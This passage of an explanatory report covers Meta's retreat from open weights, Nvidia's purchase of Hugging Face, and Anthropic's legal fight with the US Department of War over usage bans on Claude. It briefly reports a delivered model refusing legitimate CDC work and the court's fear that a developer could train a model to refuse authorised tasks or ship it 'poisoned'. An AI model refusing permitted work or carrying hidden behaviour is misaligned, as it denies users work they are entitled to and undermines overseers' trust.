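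The commercial explanation fits more of the facts. Griffin and Wagner's *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* describes how Meta began to prioritise models it could keep proprietary and charge for. Once Meta was selling access, Zuckerberg's 2024 argument no longer applied. The hosting threshold also has no safety purpose, since a company with $19 million in revenue can sell access to the same model without asking permission. Meta had reason to reopen some models because Chinese open-weight models were attracting developers who might otherwise have used its own.

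Meta published Llama's weights for strategic reasons and never had a legal duty to do so, so nobody had legal grounds to object when it stopped. Developers who had built products on Llama kept the weights they had, which is the main benefit supporters claim for openness, but they had no right to a successor.

A company's charter may not keep its models open either. OpenAI's founding certificate contained a loose promise of open source, but the company kept its leading models closed. A strict duty to publish everything would be worse, because it would force the directors to release a model they knew to be dangerous. A developer could commit to publishing each model a year after launch unless an independent body found it too dangerous. Users could then count on openness, and the developer could still refuse to release a dangerous model.

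Meta has taken a small step in this direction. A new independent committee of its board will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and audit whether releases comply, according to the newsletter Sources. It is unclear from published accounts whether the committee can block a particular release. Zuckerberg also holds a majority of Meta's votes, so he can replace directors who adopt criteria he dislikes. The committee's stated role concerns whether a model is safe enough to release, so it does not prevent Meta from withholding the weights of its next model.

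### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Most people get open weights from Hugging Face. The site had more than 18 million users and at least 3 million models when Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced in September 2026 that it would buy the company, according to UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*. The price is about $12.93 billion. Roughly $11.9 billion of that goes to Hugging Face's investors and up to $1 billion to employees who join Nvidia, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*.

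Hugging Face does not own the models that others upload, and the sale does not change their licences. But whoever runs the site can remove a model, decide how prominently it appears, and make users accept terms before downloading it. In the example of the model sold without its safeguards, Hugging Face is one of the first places the developer would send a takedown notice. Removing the model would not delete existing copies, but it would keep many casual users from getting it.

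Nvidia could use the same powers to favour models that run best on its chips, or its own open-weight models, which compete with many on the site. It also has a reason to keep the site open, because every popular free model creates demand for chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that the site will stay open to models and computing platforms from across the industry, and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it.

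The US Department of Justice has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture "a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to two unnamed people cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such questions are routine in large mergers and may not lead to any action. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

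Huang's promise, like Meta's support for open source, depends on his company's current strategy. The department could seek to make the promise a binding condition of the deal, which a court could then enforce. Without such a condition, if Nvidia broke the promise, developers could move their models to another site, and anyone with a copy could upload it again. But they would have to rebuild the audience that made Hugging Face worth nearly $13 billion.

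## Anthropic and the US Department of War: use restrictions against a state customer

Anthropic's contract with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, banned the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic knew who its customer was, whereas a developer that publishes its weights often cannot find the people who break its licence. In early 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic drop both bans. Anthropic refused, and the government declared it a risk to national security. One federal court has struck down that designation under one statute, and another court has upheld it under a second.

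### Limits that existed only on paper

The fullest account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* that Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August 2026. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Department of War used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, from March 2025, and that July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It also gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

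Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example. But it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans. Once it had supplied the model to the department or to a main contractor, it could not see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. If the department had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak. It could influence a model's behaviour only through training, before supplying it, and it could decline to supply the next model.

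### Why each side refused to give way

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered similar wording to be added to every contract the department uses to buy AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

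Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the department that Claude was not yet dependable enough to use in them, and that a mistake could kill people. He objected to surveillance partly for technical reasons too, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But he also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For instance, an agency that may lawfully buy commercial records on millions of people has never had enough staff to read them all, but with Claude it might not need that staff.

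The department objected to any supplier having a say in its operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to the bans at a meeting in December 2025, but only if the department called the company in real time to ask for one. If a commander had only minutes to respond to a swarm of drones, people could die because of the delay. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use, and Lin found no sign that anyone at Anthropic had tried to stop it.

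### Should a company set the limits?

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This argument is worth taking seriously because the government answers to voters, Congress and the courts, while Anthropic's leaders answer to its founders and a small trust. If every supplier could choose which lawful operations to support, a few executives would have a large say in defence policy, and the next company might object for much worse reasons. An army also needs to know before a war that its tools will keep working once the war starts.

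But a ban in a supply contract doesn't give the supplier a veto over what the state does. The department had accepted these terms for two years, it could buy from others, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Requiring uses to be "lawful" also gives the public less control than the word suggests, because the department's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, and people under secret surveillance may never learn enough to sue.

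The democratic argument is a persuasive case for letting elected officials decide what the military does, but a much weaker case for requiring a particular company to help. It is also weaker against Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons than against its objection to surveillance, because a manufacturer has relevant knowledge about whether its product is fit for a purpose. Anthropic's view that surveillance law is outdated is a political judgement, which elected officials have a better claim to make.

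### What the government could force a developer to do

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. that Friday to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

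The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the department and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designations, dated 3 March, relied on two statutes.

| Measure | What it does | Can it make a developer supply or alter a model? |
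|---|---|---|
| Ending a contract | Takes away the department's business | No |
| Trump's order to all agencies | Takes away all federal business | No, though he threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out |
| Designation under a 2010 law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Excludes a supplier from the department's national security systems | No |
| Designation under a 2018 law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Excludes a supplier, including as a subcontractor, from the procurements it covers | No |
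| Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors | Cuts the company off from many private customers | No |
| Defense Production Act (threatened only) | Makes companies accept defence orders and fill them first | Supply, probably; alteration, untested |

The government can use the designations to punish a refusal or to protect itself from a supplier it distrusts. Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of either law, in September 2025. It also noted that the 2018 law could exclude a company from all federal contracts, while the 2010 law applies only to the department's.

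The government could probably use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make Anthropic deliver the Claude it already sells, but it is less clear that the Act could remove the usage bans. The regulations generally let a supplier reject an order if the customer will not meet the supplier's usual terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier does not provide, unless the government directs otherwise. Anthropic could argue that its bans are usual terms. The government could reply that it wants the same model with two sentences removed from the contract, which requires no engineering.

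Anthropic would have a better defence if the government ordered it to retrain Claude to perform tasks it refuses. The nearest precedent is a 2016 case in which the FBI obtained a court order, under a different law, requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected that forcing it to write code violated its freedom of speech. The FBI then got into the phone another way and dropped the case before the court ruled on the objection. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has considered how it applies to AI models.

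### The ruling in San Francisco

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March. It could contest the designation under the 2010 law in an ordinary trial court, but a company excluded under the 2018 law must petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the notice (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

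On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which temporarily suspended Trump's and Hegseth's directives and the designation under the 2010 law. She wrote that punishing Anthropic for drawing public attention to the dispute was "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. Her order did not require the department to use Claude.

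In August the judge granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, ruling that the undisputed facts entitled it to win them without a trial. The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people for protected speech, even through measures it could lawfully take for other reasons. Anthropic therefore had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the measures, and the government then had to show that it would have taken them anyway.

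The department's own documents weakened its case. Its whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the decision. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin thought a government that really feared sabotage would not have written that. In April the government was also discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was deploying for cyber defence.

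Lin found that the government had also violated due process, because it gave Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. A response would have helped correct Michael's mistaken claim that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The government later argued instead that a future version of Claude might arrive "poisoned".

The designation also failed under the 2010 law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on its terms. Hegseth had also not explained to Congress why milder measures would not work. The government conceded that no statute authorised his ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

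The government won some points. Lin rejected the claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, because Anthropic had not shown that he clearly lacked the authority to give it. But she held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction, and her final judgment cancelled the designation under the 2010 law (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026, *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*).

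### The opposite result in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges also asked the parties in their *Order* (2026) whether Anthropic could affect a model after delivering it.

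On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the department. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, which held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the department considered necessary and authorised. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

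The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. The 2018 law covers manipulation by any person, so the government does not have to show that the supplier is an adversary. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other designation.

The judges also relied on different facts about the model. Lin relied on the facts that Anthropic cannot alter a model once it is delivered and that the department tests each new one, while Katsas relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude. All of this is true, and a delivered model can still refuse a task that its user considers legitimate. This happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. Testing would catch many such refusals but perhaps not all.

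The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. The D.C. Circuit also rejected Anthropic's free-speech and due-process claims, although the two designations arose from the same dispute and had the same date. The rulings may differ because Lin was judging a wider set of measures, including a government-wide ban and a boycott that nobody defended as lawful. Even so, the protection against retaliation looks narrower after September than it did in August.

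Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that a supplier does not become a supply-chain risk under the law by enforcing its limits in an "honest and upfront" way, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her objection identifies the main problem with the majority's reading. Most leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. If doing so openly is enough to make a developer a supply-chain risk, the department could designate almost any of them after a disagreement over terms.

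On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. For now, the department can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other agencies can still buy Claude, and contractors can use it for their other customers.

### What rivals accepted and what refusal cost

OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The court record describes the deal only through a leaked memo, in which Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the department was "safety theater". Amodei was not a neutral judge, because he had just lost the customer to OpenAI. A safety layer that OpenAI runs itself could block forbidden uses more effectively than Anthropic's unenforceable use restrictions, but it may block very little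 if the department can have it adjusted.

Google's reported terms of April 2026 gave the department more than it had asked of Anthropic, because Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters at the department's request. Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic.

Anthropic's refusal therefore changed who supplied the department more than it limited what the department could do. Hegseth had made a similar point to Amodei in February, saying that other suppliers had never raised these concerns.

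The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The blacklisting threatened far more revenue. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

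Most of the feared loss probably never happened, because Lin's injunction came within a month. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the department cancelled Anthropic's contracts, but the government argued in the San Francisco case that Anthropic had not yet lost any federal contract. In November, while the second designation was still in force, Anthropic completed its record stock-market listing.

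Anthropic's leaders could not have counted on any of this when they refused. They had heard Hegseth's threat two days earlier, so they knowingly risked much more than the $200 million. They could also afford the risk, whereas a smaller supplier that depended on defence work might have gone bankrupt before a court could hear its case. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment.

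### Powers the rulings leave alone

Neither court gave Anthropic a right to sell to the government on its own terms. Lin repeatedly noted that the department may choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. The department can also make "any lawful use" a condition of every purchase, as Hegseth has done. A developer that wants to keep its use restrictions must then give up those sales, but the government may not punish it for explaining why.

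Congress could settle the question either way. It could forbid the military to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which would protect the public much better than one company's contract because the ban would apply whichever model the department bought. It could instead require AI suppliers to sell to the military without use restrictions. Anthropic would then have to argue that the law itself was unconstitutional, and Lin's finding of retaliation would not help it much, because a general law does not single out a critic.

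The government could also try to take the weights. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Congress could create a new power to requisition models, though the Constitution would require fair payment. Taking the weights would give the government a working copy of the model, but it would still need skilled people to improve it.

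Buying elsewhere, the simplest of these options, is attractive only while competitors' models are good enough. In April 2026, while the department was defending its designation of Anthropic in both courts, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had begun deploying Mythos. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited these reports.
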